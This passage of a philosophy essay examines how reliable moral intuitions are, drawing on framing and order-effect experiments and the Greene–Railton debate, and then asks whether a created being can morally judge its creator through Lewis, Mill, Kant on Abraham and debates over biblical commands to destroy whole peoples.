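Kumar and May give the example of a study of parole decisions, in which judges granted parole to about 65% of applicants just after a meal and to almost none just before one. Whether a judge has eaten is clearly irrelevant to whether a prisoner deserves parole. They caution that one study is not enough to establish the cause. Even if hunger is the cause, the study shows only that the judges are inconsistent, not whether they are too harsh when hungry or too lenient when full.

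To decide which judgement to give up, we need to know which we have more independent reason to believe. Singer argued that if we must save a child drowning in a pond, we must also save starving children abroad. Kumar and May cite an experiment suggesting that people judge these cases differently merely because one child is nearby. If that is right, and we are more confident that we must save the drowning child than that we may ignore the starving ones, we should accept Singer's conclusion.

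This approach gives the utilitarian less help with trolley cases. If people distinguish Footbridge from Switch for a bad reason, they can become consistent either by approving of pushing or by condemning the bystander who turns the trolley, as Thomson eventually did. According to Kumar and May, Greene prefers the utilitarian answer because it would be a "cognitive miracle" if our automatic reactions were reliable about unfamiliar problems, where we lack evolutionary, cultural and personal experience. Kumar and May agree that we shouldn't trust a reaction without adequate experience behind it, but deny that this discredits deontological intuitions in general. An intuition that slavery violates people's autonomy, for instance, may reflect what makes slavery wrong regardless of its effects on total well-being.

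Organ transplants are new, but people have plenty of experience with killing some people to benefit others. To use Kumar and May's method against the verdict on Transplant, a utilitarian could compare the surgeon with the driver who steers his trolley towards one workman. She would have to show that people distinguish the two cases because of something trivial, such as the scalpel, rather than because the surgeon attacks someone who was in no danger. If people approved of the operation when a machine performed it, critics of utilitarianism would have to reconsider. They might decide that the surgeon may operate, or that the driver may not turn the trolley.

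## How reliable are moral intuitions when tested?

A utilitarian needs experiments to show that people distinguish the surgeon from the trolley driver for a trivial reason. Psychologists can test whether a verdict on Transplant changes when they alter only the wording, the order of the questions or the reader's mood. If it changes, one of the two answers must be wrong, because the surgeon does the same thing in both versions. Consistent answers may both be right or both be wrong, and psychologists can't check them against the moral truth.

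McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) accept the same limit in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*. They say psychology can't show that a moral belief is justified, but it can show that people's judgements are unreliable to the extent that they respond to things both sides consider irrelevant.

### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses these experiments against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. His argument concerns framing effects, which are changes in judgement that result from how someone presents a case and not from anything in the case. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets it out in steps that we can paraphrase as follows:

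- If an intuition arises in conditions that make it unreliable, and we ought to know this, we need other beliefs to confirm it.
- Framing effects make intuitions unreliable in the conditions where they occur.
- They occur in many conditions.
- We ought to know that they do.
- So in those conditions, we need other beliefs to confirm our moral intuitions.

A critic of utilitarianism could accept this conclusion and still argue from Transplant, but she would first have to confirm her intuition, perhaps by checking that the operation still seems wrong when described differently. She couldn't follow Huemer in treating the fact that it seems wrong as enough on its own.

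### Wording

In the best-known framing experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to imagine that a disease was about to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% preferred the first programme. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% preferred it.

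Petrinovich and O'Neill found a similar effect in Switch. People were more willing to turn the trolley when the question described this as saving the five rather than killing the one, although everyone knew that five would live and one would die. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an online review of this research, also covers an earlier experiment by Petrinovich, in which the wording made a fairly large difference in both samples, one of 361 people and one of 60.

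McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments of this type, with 49,564 participants. They measured the effect by Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). The average effect was 0.50, which psychologists call medium. But journals are more likely to publish striking results, and small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing. When the researchers estimated what the missing studies would have found, the average fell to 0.22.

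Even the lower figure may be only weak evidence about Transplant. About 85% of the results came from the disease problem or variations on it, in which people mostly choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. They don't have to decide whether to kill one person to save others.

### Order

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which cases are presented affects even professional philosophers' moral judgments. They tested 324 philosophers, 753 academics in other fields and 1,389 people who were not academics. In one question, participants compared taking a vest from someone who needs it with failing to give him one. Among the philosophers, 38% judged the two equally good or bad if they read about the act first, but 25% did if they read about the omission first. The figures were 38% and 17% for ethicists with doctorates, and 44% and 33% for non-academics.

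The order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers accepted. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether they accepted the principle that killing one person as a means of saving several is morally worse than killing him as a side effect. Many people use this principle to distinguish Footbridge from Switch. Of the philosophers who had read the side-effect cases first, 62% accepted it, compared with 46% of those who had read the other cases first. Perhaps they were adjusting the principle to fit the verdicts they had just given. Reflective equilibrium calls for such adjustments, but here the verdicts depended partly on the order of the cases.

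Some verdicts are much steadier than others. Lanteri and colleagues gave 62 people both Switch and Footbridge. Turning the trolley was acceptable to 94% of those who read Switch first, but to 78% of those who had just read Footbridge. Pushing the man was acceptable to 46% in one order and 48% in the other. People disagreed about Footbridge, but the order mainly affected the judgment that turning the trolley is acceptable, which utilitarians share.

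The order of the cases can also change what an experiment seems to show about what causes an intuition. Wiegmann and colleagues asked people about pushing the man and about dropping him through a trapdoor. When participants began with the case they found most acceptable, 76% said the agent should not push and 52% said he should not open the trapdoor, which seems to support Greene's suggestion about personal force. When they began with the least acceptable case, both figures were 80%, which doesn't support his suggestion. Each group had only 25 people, so neither result is secure.

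### Disgust

Wheatley and Haidt (2005) tested whether a feeling unrelated to a story could change people's verdicts on it. They hypnotised people to feel disgust when they read the word "often". One story was about Dan, a student representative who often picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. About a third of the people who felt the disgust thought Dan had done something morally suspect, and one wrote that "it just seems like he's up to something".

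The two experiments had only 45 and 63 participants, and later research has cast doubt on the idea. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin 2015) combined the experiments on induced disgust and, according to McDonald and colleagues, found a weaker effect than many moral psychologists had claimed. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey, also covers experiments in which researchers used foul smells, film clips or hand-washing to make people feel disgusted or clean. Several direct replications failed, and the pattern of published results suggests that many unsuccessful studies were never published. The survey concludes that the evidence doesn't support a real effect.

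A utilitarian therefore has little reason to think that a passing mood explains the verdict on Transplant. But the case itself causes the horror people feel at the thought of cutting up a healthy man, so experiments with bad smells don't show whether that horror is misleading.

Magalotti (2024) argues that emotions can sometimes still provide justification despite evidence that they are unreliable. Hutton (2024), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, argues that a person with unreliable emotions can still form beliefs reliably if she learns to notice when an emotion doesn't fit the situation. For example, a reader who realises she is angry about something else can put off judging the surgeon until she has calmed down.

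### How many verdicts does framing change?

Demaree-Cotton objects to Sinnott-Armstrong's second step. She argues that framing makes an intuition unreliable only if the framing is likely enough to determine what the person believes. She estimates this likelihood by comparing the percentages of people who give a given verdict under each framing.

One of Demaree-Cotton's examples is an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron. Nick is selling a car that he knows may soon break down, and he lies about this to the buyer, Kathy. In one version Kathy is a stranger, and in the other she is a friend. Of the participants who read the stranger version first, 88% thought lying to the friend was worse. Of those who read the friend version first, 66% thought so. From this difference of 22 percentage points, Demaree-Cotton infers that a randomly chosen participant had a 22% chance of answering differently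 if the order had been different, and a 78% chance of giving the same answer.

She did the same for every suitable experiment she knew of. In those with a statistically significant framing effect, about 80% of judgements on average would have stayed the same. The figures for individual experiments ranged from 60% to 96%. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of a belief too unreliable to be justified is one with a 45% chance of being wrong, so she concludes that he hasn't shown moral intuitions to be that unreliable.

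However, her subtraction gives only the smallest number of people who could have changed their answers. Among 100 people like those who judged Nick, 88 would say in one order that the lie to a friend was worse, and 66 would say so in the other. If the order only ever pushes people in one direction, 22 of them change their minds. But perhaps the 12 who disagree in the first order would all agree in the second. Then 34 people would change in one direction and 12 in the other, making 46. The experiment's results are consistent with either number, and with those in between.

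People sometimes do move in opposite directions. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich used Williams's example of the man who can save a group of people by shooting one of them. They asked some participants what "you" must do and others what "Jim" must do:

| | "You" must shoot | "Jim" must shoot |
|---|---|---|
| Non-philosophers | 19% | 53% |
| Philosophers | 36% | 9% |

In a group with equal numbers of each, the averages would be 27.5% and 31%. The difference suggests that the wording changed fewer than 4% of the answers, but it must have changed at least 30%. Demaree-Cotton doubts that this change of wording is morally irrelevant, since readers know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's. Even so, the example shows how a small difference between averages can hide many changes.

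To count the changes directly, researchers have to give the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021), and say their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. This method also has a drawback, because participants who recognise the second version may repeat their first answer to look consistent.

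Even if we knew exactly how many people change their verdict with the framing, we would not know how often people are right. If 20% would change their verdict, each of them is wrong under one of the two framings, so on average at least 10% of people are wrong. The true figure could be much higher, since the other 80% could be wrong under both.

There is also no agreed error rate at which an intuition stops being justified. The philosopher Joshua May has argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgements, and only slightly. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) disputes his estimates and argues that framing would be a problem even if they were right. One reason might be that moral mistakes can do serious harm. We might accept a one-in-ten chance of error when judging a lie to a car buyer, but not when judging an execution.

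### Small shifts and strong intuitions

A framing effect can shift everyone's reaction slightly and still leave most verdicts unchanged. Suppose people's reactions to a case follow a bell curve along a scale from "clearly fine" to "clearly wrong", and a person condemns the act if her reaction passes a certain point. If a new wording makes the act seem slightly better to everyone, only the people who were just past that point will change their verdicts.

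We can use the two averages from McDonald and colleagues to see how many people that would be:

| Share who condemn the act at first | After a shift of 0.22 | After a shift of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 31% |
| 70% | 62% | 51% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% |

The smaller shift changes about 4% of verdicts if 90% of people condemn the act, and about 9% if opinion is evenly divided. So rewording should usually change fewer verdicts when nearly everyone shares an intuition than when the case is borderline.

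But in this example, the act seems less wrong to everybody, including the people who still condemn it. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, bases his reply to defences like Demaree-Cotton's on this point. Even if framing rarely changes which intuitions people have, it can change how strong they are, and he thinks this is a problem for moral philosophy in its own right. Philosophers rely on the strength of intuitions. A utilitarian may accept a mildly counterintuitive result but not a shocking one, and how shocking it is may depend partly on how her critic describes the case.

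How much would a verdict that sometimes depends on framing matter to someone undecided about utilitarianism? In the earlier worked example, she had the intuition about Transplant with probability 0.9 if utilitarianism was false and 0.3 if it was true, and it lowered her confidence in the theory from 0.5 to 0.25. Suppose that one time in five, framing alone settles her verdict, and is equally likely to settle it either way. The probabilities become:

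If utilitarianism is false: (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82

If utilitarianism is true: (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.34

Her confidence in utilitarianism would now fall to about 0.29 instead of 0.25, so the intuition is still evidence, though slightly weaker than before. Framing effects of this size would weaken it more if critics always told the story in the way that made the operation look worst.

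### Intuitions as the product of learning

Railton argues that moral feelings can reflect knowledge we can't easily put into words, which gives us a positive reason to trust them. He bases this view on research into learning systems that humans share with other mammals. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, describes one of Railton's examples. A defence lawyer in a murder trial has presented strong evidence, but she senses that the jury isn't listening and can't at first say why. She abandons her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins the case. Her feeling draws on years of dealing with people. Experienced chess players similarly see that a move is good before they work out why.

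If moral intuitions are like this, a person who can't defend her verdict on Transplant may still have good grounds for it. Railton also thinks intuitions can improve. Many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage, and he suggests they did so largely because they came to know gay relatives, friends and colleagues, not because they heard a new argument.

Greene accepts most of this. He once suggested that humans have an inborn aversion to close-up violence, but he now thinks learning plays the main part. He says, though, that good learning needs a representative set of cases and feedback that matches the values we want to act on. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean, but she won't know how to fish through the ice in Manitoba. And if her instructor praises her for catching the wrong fish, more practice won't help.

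### Contested cases

Greene thinks the feedback is often bad where groups disagree, as they do about abortion or capital punishment. People learn what their own group approves of, and the group rewards them for agreeing. Greene adapts Railton's courtroom example to show this. A prosecutor as sensitive to the jury's feelings as Railton's defence lawyer could use the same skill to play on the jury's racial prejudices and get an innocent man convicted, since nothing in the skill itself makes people use it well.

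He adds that when moral intuitions conflict, they must be wrong at least half the time. This is true of any two people who contradict each other, since at least one is mistaken, but not of a whole population unless opinion is evenly divided. If nine people in ten share an intuition, perhaps only the tenth is wrong.

### Unfamiliar cases

For cases like Footbridge, Greene thinks the problem is the range of experience people have learned from. He explains this with an experiment on rats. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food. They then let it eat until it wants no more and put it back in the cage. Under some conditions, it keeps pressing the lever anyway.

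Psychologists explain this by distinguishing two kinds of learning. In model-based learning, an animal learns what its actions lead to, so it can stop when it no longer wants the result. In model-free learning, it attaches a value directly to the action. Model-free learning takes much less effort and usually works well, but the animal keeps repeating the action out of habit when it no longer does any good.

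Greene thinks we learned to recoil from violence in the second way, because violence nearly always ends badly. In Footbridge, we imagine an act of violence that has the best possible result, and we still recoil, just as the rat still presses the lever. Like Hare, Greene is glad that people have the aversion but denies that it is a good guide to such cases. Unlike Hare, he can support his explanation with independent evidence, from research on how animals and people learn.

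The comparison works because we know that the rat pressed the lever to get food, and that pressing it is pointless when the rat is full. A critic of utilitarianism doesn't accept that the only point of refusing to kill is to get a better outcome. Greene himself says that whether feedback is good depends on what we ultimately value. So before we can say experience has misled us about Transplant, we have to decide whether anything matters besides consequences.

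Greene anticipates the objection that utilitarians rely on intuitions too. He replies that the belief that happiness is good isn't attached to any particular kind of action, so it can't be a leftover habit like the rat's. This removes one reason to doubt the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is true. His explanation of why utilitarianism seems to face so many counterexamples is better. Utilitarianism gives a definite answer to every case, so critics can always invent one in which a horrible act does the most good. It is much harder to find counterexamples to a view that says only that we should be virtuous.

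*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* rejects the other side of the dispute, Railton's optimism, and discusses a similar defense of intuitions by James Woodward and John Allman. It argues that even if sophisticated learning produces our intuitions, philosophers still need to give reasons for trusting the particular ones they use. This seems right, since a good learning system can learn the wrong thing from bad examples. But this requirement applies to both sides. The critic must explain why experience would make her a good judge of the surgeon, and the utilitarian must explain why we should trust her belief that only well-being matters.

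Framing experiments can't settle this dispute because both sides predict the same result. If Greene is right about Footbridge, the verdict should stay the same when the order of the cases changes, just as the rat keeps pressing the lever. It should also stay the same if Railton is right and people have learned something true about violence. A better test would compare people with different experience. Those who have often had to harm some people to help others, such as military commanders, might judge these cases differently. If they did, we would still have to ask whether they had learned more about right and wrong or had just got used to doing harm.

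### Which intuitions do better?

Demaree-Cotton expects framing to matter less in everyday cases than in the ones psychologists usually test. Most experiments use strange dilemmas with no obvious right answer. Research outside ethics suggests that framing has less effect, or none, when people already have strong opinions. Russ Shafer-Landau insists that no change of wording would shake his belief that it is wrong to torture a child, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that would prove him wrong. But Demaree-Cotton admits that her expectation about everyday cases still needs testing.

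People may also be more consistent about what counts for or against an act than about whether the act is right overall. In *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, Andow (2019) asked participants questions such as whether an innocent bystander's death counts against pushing him. Framing had little effect on the answers, but in some of his experiments about a third of the participants disagreed with statements that were supposed to be obvious.

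In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh (2021) suspected that participants in earlier experiments had misread the question as asking whether pushing was wrong. He repeated two of the experiments with 427 and 399 participants. With the original questions, 70% and 66% agreed. When he explained the question more fully and asked separately what the person in the story should do, agreement rose to 90% and 87%. A similar proportion correctly answered a simple puzzle about who was shortest. With the original questions, 91% said that saving five lives counted in favour of turning the trolley if they read Switch first, but only 62% did if they read Footbridge first. With the new questions, the order made no significant difference.

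These results may overstate how reliable the intuitions are. The new version told participants that the bystander's death "is a negative aspect" of pushing him and then asked whether they agreed that it counted against doing so, which makes it hard to say no. More importantly, a utilitarian also thinks that the death counts against pushing him, but that five deaths count for more. So the intuitions that do best in these experiments are ones that both sides share, and we can't use them to decide which side is right.

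The verdict on Footbridge is more useful to the critic, because it conflicts with utilitarianism and the order of the cases barely affects it. If the verdict on Transplant is equally steady, the critic can reasonably reply that it isn't just a product of how the case is worded. The utilitarian would then have to argue, as Greene does, that people consistently judge the case wrongly.

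## Can a created being's moral judgement count against its creator?

Utilitarians trace the verdict on Transplant to upbringing, habit or natural selection, and nobody accuses these of doing wrong. But when a created being judges its creator, it is judging the agent that gave it its moral sense.

Suppose a woman watches her young son die of a painful disease. She decides that if a god could have cured him and did nothing, that god did wrong. A believer replies that the god gave her the moral sense she is using. If so, she is a created reasoner, a being who owes her capacity for moral judgement to the agent she judges.

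The believer may mean only that a good god would have given people a moral sense that makes them protest at suffering, so a person's protest is weak evidence against that god. Or the believer may be making the stronger claim that a creature is not entitled to use its moral standard against its creator at all, in which case the protest does not count as evidence.

### The stream and its source

In *Mere Christianity*, C. S. Lewis argues that a created being's moral judgement cannot count against its creator. He thinks God gave people free will, although they could do terrible things with it, because love and goodness are impossible without it. Some readers will think this does not justify the harm. Lewis answers that all our power to reason comes from God, so we could no more be right when God is wrong than a stream could rise higher than its source. He thinks that anyone who argues against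 God is therefore undermining their own ability to argue.

Lewis gives a more careful argument in "De Futilitate", an essay that the website Lewisiana tentatively dates to 1943. He imagines someone who looks at the waste and cruelty in nature and decides that a wicked being made it all. We can set out the reply in steps:

- If a wicked being made the world, he also made our minds, including the standard by which we call him wicked.
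- We can't trust a moral standard that comes from a wicked being.
- If we can't trust the standard, we can't use it to condemn him.

So the accuser must either drop the accusation or accept that her standard has a good source.

The second step is doubtful, because a wicked being can have reasons to make an accurate instrument. A grocer who cheats his customers needs one accurate pair of scales to know how much he is stealing. A cruel creator might want his creatures to understand exactly how badly he was treating them. Lewis could answer that the accuser has no evidence that her creator was cruel in this way. That is fair, and anyone who learned that a wicked being had designed her conscience would have a reason to worry about its accuracy, but she could do so without contradicting herself.

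The argument also applies only to people who believe in a wicked creator. Most people who object to suffering conclude instead that there is no good creator. They can suppose, for the sake of argument, that a good god gave them a reliable moral sense. They then use that sense to judge that what he does is wrong, and infer that the supposition is false. They never have to trust a wicked source. But they need another account of where their moral sense came from, and may then face Street's questions about evolution.

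### Can a pupil correct her teacher?

Lewis's comparison with a stream relies on the unstated premise that a product can't exceed or correct its source. Gravity keeps a stream from rising above its source, but many other things aren't limited in this way. For example, a lens grinder with poor eyesight can make a telescope that shows other people moons he can't see himself.

Teaching is a closer comparison. Suppose a teacher shows a girl how to do long multiplication and then writes 14 × 27 = 368 on the board. She works it out and correctly gets 378, although everything she knows about multiplication came from him. She can correct him because the method doesn't depend on his authority and works on his sums as well as hers.

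A defender of Lewis will say that an all-knowing god, unlike a teacher, doesn't make mistakes. This is a real difference, because nobody can correct a being who is never wrong. But the god is beyond correction because of his knowledge, not because he created us. An all-knowing stranger who had nothing to do with our creation would be just as hard to correct.

Even if the god had perfect moral knowledge, a person could still accuse him of doing wrong. Suppose the teacher taught the girl that cheating is wrong, and she later catches him selling exam answers. She can accuse him of breaking a rule they both know without claiming to know more about ethics than he does. Likewise, the woman whose son died could accept that the god understands right and wrong far better than she does and still accuse him of not acting on that understanding. Lewis would say that God is perfectly good and always acts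 on what he knows, but this assumes the goodness she is disputing.

Perhaps Lewis had a closer connection in mind. A teacher trains a pupil and then stops, but for Lewis God may supply our power to reason all the time, as a lamp supplies the light in a mirror, and a mirror can't be brighter than the lamp. But then the judgement that a child should not suffer like this also comes from God, so the believer can't use its origin as a reason to dismiss it. She has to say that something, perhaps human sinfulness, has distorted it, and explain why the same thing hasn't distorted the judgements she agrees with. Singer had much the same problem when he tried to discard some intuitions and keep others.

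A created being's moral judgement could not count against its creator if the creator simply made up right and wrong, just as a player cannot show the inventor of a board game that he has its rules wrong. But as Wes Morriston (2012) remarks in *Ethical Criticism of the Bible*, someone who sets no limits on what God could do and still be good faces the problem of giving any significance to the claim that God is good.

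### Mansel and Mill on what "good" means

The Oxford philosopher and clergyman Henry Mansel came close to this problem in his lectures *The Limits of Religious Thought* (1858), where he argued that human minds can't grasp what an infinite being is like. He said the highest human morality doesn't account for the way God runs the world, where innocent people suffer for the crimes of others and the wicked often prosper. He had no doubt that these facts are compatible with God's infinite goodness, but he thought we can't know how, because human goodness is not an adequate model for God's.

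Mansel's defence does not combine easily with Lewis's. Lewis says we can't use our moral standard against God because it comes from him, while Mansel says we can't because God's goodness may be of another kind. But if God's goodness is the source of ours, we would expect the two to be at least somewhat alike.

John Stuart Mill (1865) answered Mansel in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy*. He argued that making something infinite doesn't change what kind of thing it is. Infinite goodness must still be goodness, just as infinite space would still be space. For Mill, saying that God's goodness may differ in kind from ours amounts to saying that God may not be good.

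Mill also pointed out that Mansel relied on revelation. We can rely on what God reveals only if we think he is truthful, and truthfulness is a moral quality like justice or mercy. If God's truthfulness could be as different from ours as Mansel thought his goodness might be, we could learn nothing from God's promises about what he will do.

Mill said that if somebody convinced him that an incomprehensible power rules the world, he could accept it and would bear his fate as well as he could. But he would not call that power good, even if it could send him to hell for refusing.

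Mansel replied in *The Philosophy of the Conditioned* that we already use the word "good" of people with very different duties. A good father and a good son have different duties, but the word still means something common to both. This is reasonable, since we accept a judge locking people up but wouldn't accept it from a neighbour. But we know what judges are for, and we would stop calling her a good judge if she locked people up at random. So Mansel's examples show that a good god might have different duties from ours, but not that a god could be good whatever he did.

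Lewis sides with Mill. In *The Problem of Pain*, he says that a god wiser than we are must disagree with us about many things, including good and evil. But he argues that if what seems evil to us may be good to God, then calling God good says only that he is "we know not what". We would obey him out of fear, if at all, and would be just as ready to obey an all-powerful fiend.

Lewis's solution is that God's goodness differs from ours as a perfect circle differs from a child's first attempt to draw a wheel. When the child has learned to draw, she will see that the circle is what she was trying to make from the beginning.

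This gives the created reasoner more standing than the stream analogy did. A child who can't draw a good circle should expect people to correct her wheel, but she can still tell that a square isn't a circle, and she can refuse to believe anyone who says it is a perfect one. Similarly, we can ask whether something God has apparently done looks like a better version of what we already call good or like the opposite, and we have to use our own standard to answer.

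### Kant on Abraham

In Genesis, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, then stops him at the last moment. Judaism, Christianity and Islam all praise Abraham for being willing to do it, as Palmquist and Rudisill (2009) note in *Three Perspectives on Abraham's Defense against Kant's Charge of Immoral Conduct*. Immanuel Kant thought Abraham should have refused. Moral Apologetics' *Matt Flannagan and Paul Copan's Did God Really Command Genocide?*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, quotes the answer Kant wanted him to give: "That I ought not kill my good son is quite certain". But Kant thought Abraham could never be certain that the voice was God's.

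Kant, in *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason*, makes the same argument about an inquisitor deciding whether to put a heretic to death. The inquisitor knows it is wrong to kill people for their beliefs. His only evidence that God wants the heretic killed comes from old documents, which he may have misunderstood. According to the Jewish Theological Seminary's *What Did Abraham Actually Know?*, Kant objects less to what God might permit than to Abraham's confidence that God had spoken.

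If God never commands anything wrong, then it can't be true both that Abraham would be wrong to kill Isaac and that God has told him to, so Abraham's confidence in those two claims can't add up to more than 1. If he is 0.99 confident that killing Isaac would be wrong, he can be at most 0.01 confident that the command came from God. If the voice had already made him 0.9 confident that it did, he must lower one of the two figures, and Kant says he should lower his confidence that the command came from God.

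Abraham's conscience can still count against the voice telling him to sacrifice Isaac, even if God gave him that conscience. He would then have two apparent messages from God, one through his conscience and one through the voice. Since both seem to come from God, their source gives him no reason to prefer the voice.

Moral Apologetics reports two objections to Kant by the philosopher Philip Quinn. First, we are seldom as certain about morality as Kant supposed. Quinn accepts that we can be certain it is wrong to torture children for fun, but thoughtful people disagree about war, euthanasia and much else. Second, he saw no reason in principle why someone could not be at least as certain that God was speaking as they are about morality. Quinn may be right about both, but Kant could answer the first without claiming certainty about morality in general, because he needs to claim only that Abraham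 should be surer that killing his son is wrong than that the voice is God's.

Defenders of Abraham can also argue that he had unusually good evidence about who was speaking. In *Yahweh Wars and the Canaanites*, Copan (2009) points out that God had already given the elderly Abraham a son and promised him descendants through that son. Abraham told his servants that he and Isaac would both return, and the New Testament says he thought God could raise the dead. If he expected to get Isaac back, the order may have seemed less terrible to him, but he would still have had to kill his son on the basis of that expectation.

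Kant's Abraham uses his moral judgement to decide whether God gave the order, and never concludes that God is wicked. The bereaved mother can't use hers that way, because she can't doubt that her son has died. If an all-powerful god exists, that god let him die, so her judgement bears on whether such a god is good.

### Whose standard is the critic using?

People can object to God's conduct without accepting any moral standard themselves. In an internal criticism, the critic uses the believer's moral standard to argue that the believer's views conflict with each other. In an external criticism, the critic claims that the standard they apply is true.

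Suppose a restaurant calls itself vegan but cooks with butter. A customer who eats steak every night can point this out. If the owner asks where she got the idea that butter is wrong, she can say that she doesn't think it is wrong, but he claims to. A vegan who tells a steakhouse to stop selling meat, however, has to defend the claim that selling meat is wrong.

Lewis recalls in *Mere Christianity* that he once rejected God because the universe seemed so cruel and unjust. He then asked where he had got his idea of justice, since nobody calls a line crooked without some idea of a straight one. That question does not weaken an internal criticism. If a believer thinks that God is just and all-powerful, and that no just being would let a child suffer for nothing, then such suffering conflicts with her beliefs, even if the critic thinks justice is an illusion. Lewis himself says in *The Problem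 of Pain* that pain would be no problem unless we had good assurance that ultimate reality is "righteous and loving".

To answer an internal criticism, the believer has to explain why a just god might allow the suffering. Lewis tries to do this by pointing out that wood firm enough for a beam is also firm enough to hit a neighbour with. He argues that if God softened every beam somebody was about to use as a weapon, nobody could do wrong and nobody would be free. This may not explain a child's illness, but it is at least the right kind of answer, because it offers a reason for allowing suffering.

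The question about justice matters more to an external critic. Lewis saw that if his idea of justice was only a private fancy, he could no longer say that the universe was really unjust. But that question is a request for an explanation, and people can know things before they can explain how they know them. They can know arithmetic, for example, although philosophers still disagree about how we know anything about numbers. The critic could also agree with Street that values depend on our attitudes, and condemn the god by human standards. Whether moral knowledge is itself evidence for a god is a separate question.

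An internal criticism shows only that the believer has to give something up. She might decide that God is not just, or not all-powerful. She might also deny that a just god would have stepped in. Mansel's view that divine justice need not resemble ours allows her to do this, but she then has to answer Mill.

### Commands to destroy whole peoples

In some passages of the Hebrew Bible, God orders the Israelites to wipe out other nations. Moses tells them to leave nothing that breathes alive in the nearby cities of Canaan. Later, the prophet Samuel gives King Saul an order from God to kill the Amalekites, including their infants. *Did God Command Canaanite Genocide?*, a set of lecture slides, summarises Morriston's argument about these passages:

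- God exists and is morally perfect.
- So he would not command one nation to exterminate another unless he had a morally sufficient reason.
- According to several texts, he did command this.
- It is highly unlikely that he had such a reason.
- So it is highly unlikely that everything the Old Testament says about God is true.

This is an internal criticism, since it uses the believer's own premise that God is perfect. As in Kant's argument about Abraham, the conclusion is that God probably didn't give the order. Morriston accepts the view of most biblical scholars that the massacres didn't happen as the Bible describes them, but he thinks we can still ask whether the god in the story deserves worship.

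Morriston supports the fourth step by examining the reasons the texts give for the killings. The Canaanites were to die to stop them teaching the Israelites their religious practices. The philosopher Richard Swinburne compares this to killing people with a lethal infectious disease who refuse to stay in isolation. Morriston worries that the comparison would also apply to outspoken atheists today. He adds that, according to the Bible, the Israelites later took up the practices anyway. The Amalekites were to die because their ancestors had attacked the Israelites hundreds of years earlier, and Morriston thinks a just god would not punish people for that.

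Eleonore Stump, another philosopher, objects that if we reject a text because it conflicts with our moral intuitions, we make those intuitions the standard, and the text can no longer correct us as a revelation is supposed to. Morriston replies that each can correct the other. One passage may make us see something we had missed, and our intuitions, which scripture has helped to form, may give us good reason to reject another. This is close to wide reflective equilibrium. He also thinks the biblical writers did something similar. Exodus says that God punishes children for their parents' sins, but Ezekiel announces that God will not. Stump's own interpretation of the Amalekite story is meant to leave our deepest moral intuitions intact.

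Copan's main reply is that phrases like "all that breathes" were standard exaggerations in ancient accounts of war. In the book of Judges, for example, the men of Judah put Jerusalem to the sword, but its inhabitants still live there afterwards. Following the biblical scholar Richard Hess, Copan thinks Jericho was a fort with perhaps a hundred soldiers or fewer, and that the attack probably killed no women or children except any who were fighting. If he is right, God ordered something much less terrible. Copan is still judging God by our own standard, and arguing that God did better by it than we thought.

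Copan also considers what to say if God did order the Israelites to kill women and children. He stresses that the order applied only to one period and belonged to a plan to bless every nation, including the Canaanites. He then borrows a comparison from Lewis. If a trusted friend fails to turn up, we should give him the benefit of the doubt, and we may feel ashamed of having doubted him when he arrives with a full explanation. This is good advice about friends, but how much we should trust someone depends on what he has apparently done, and a missed appointment is much easier to excuse than an order to kill children.

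Copan describes an experiment that shows how much a moral judgement can depend on who carried out the act. In 1966, the psychologist Georges Tamarin asked 1,066 schoolchildren about the destruction of Jericho, and two-thirds approved of what Joshua did. When he replaced Joshua with a "General Lin" in ancient China, 7% approved and 75% disapproved. A believer could say that the stories differ morally if the children thought God had ordered only the first attack, while a critic could say that the children made excuses for a hero they had learned to admire, and we can't tell from the figures which is right.

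Copan and the theologian Matthew Flannagan reply to Morriston in more detail in a later book. According to Moral Apologetics, they argue that the passage about Canaanite practices gives the Israelites a reason to obey, which need not be God's reason for giving the order. They also think Morriston's claim that God had better ways to protect the Israelites proves too much. God could stop theft far more efficiently than any court, but a good god could still want people to set up courts. This is true, but setting up courts doesn't require killing infants, and the worse a method is, the stronger the reason someone needs for choosing it over the alternatives.

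Copan and Flannagan also draw on the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks God's commands can't depart too far from what we already believe about right and wrong, although some of our beliefs may need correcting. Moral Apologetics explains that a belief is non-negotiable if giving it up would destroy our whole idea of goodness, and sets out two rules that Copan and Flannagan derive from this. We should reject any supposed command from God that violates a non-negotiable moral belief. We should reject one that violates a negotiable moral belief when we have better grounds for the belief than for thinking God gave the command.

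The second rule is very like Kant's argument. So Copan and Flannagan agree with Morriston that people may use their moral judgement to decide what God has commanded. But they disagree with him about how firm the ban on killing innocent people is. They think it can have exceptions, such as shooting down a hijacked plane before it hits a building full of people. Morriston could accept that exception and still deny that killing the infants of a defeated enemy is another.

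### Could God have reasons we can't see?

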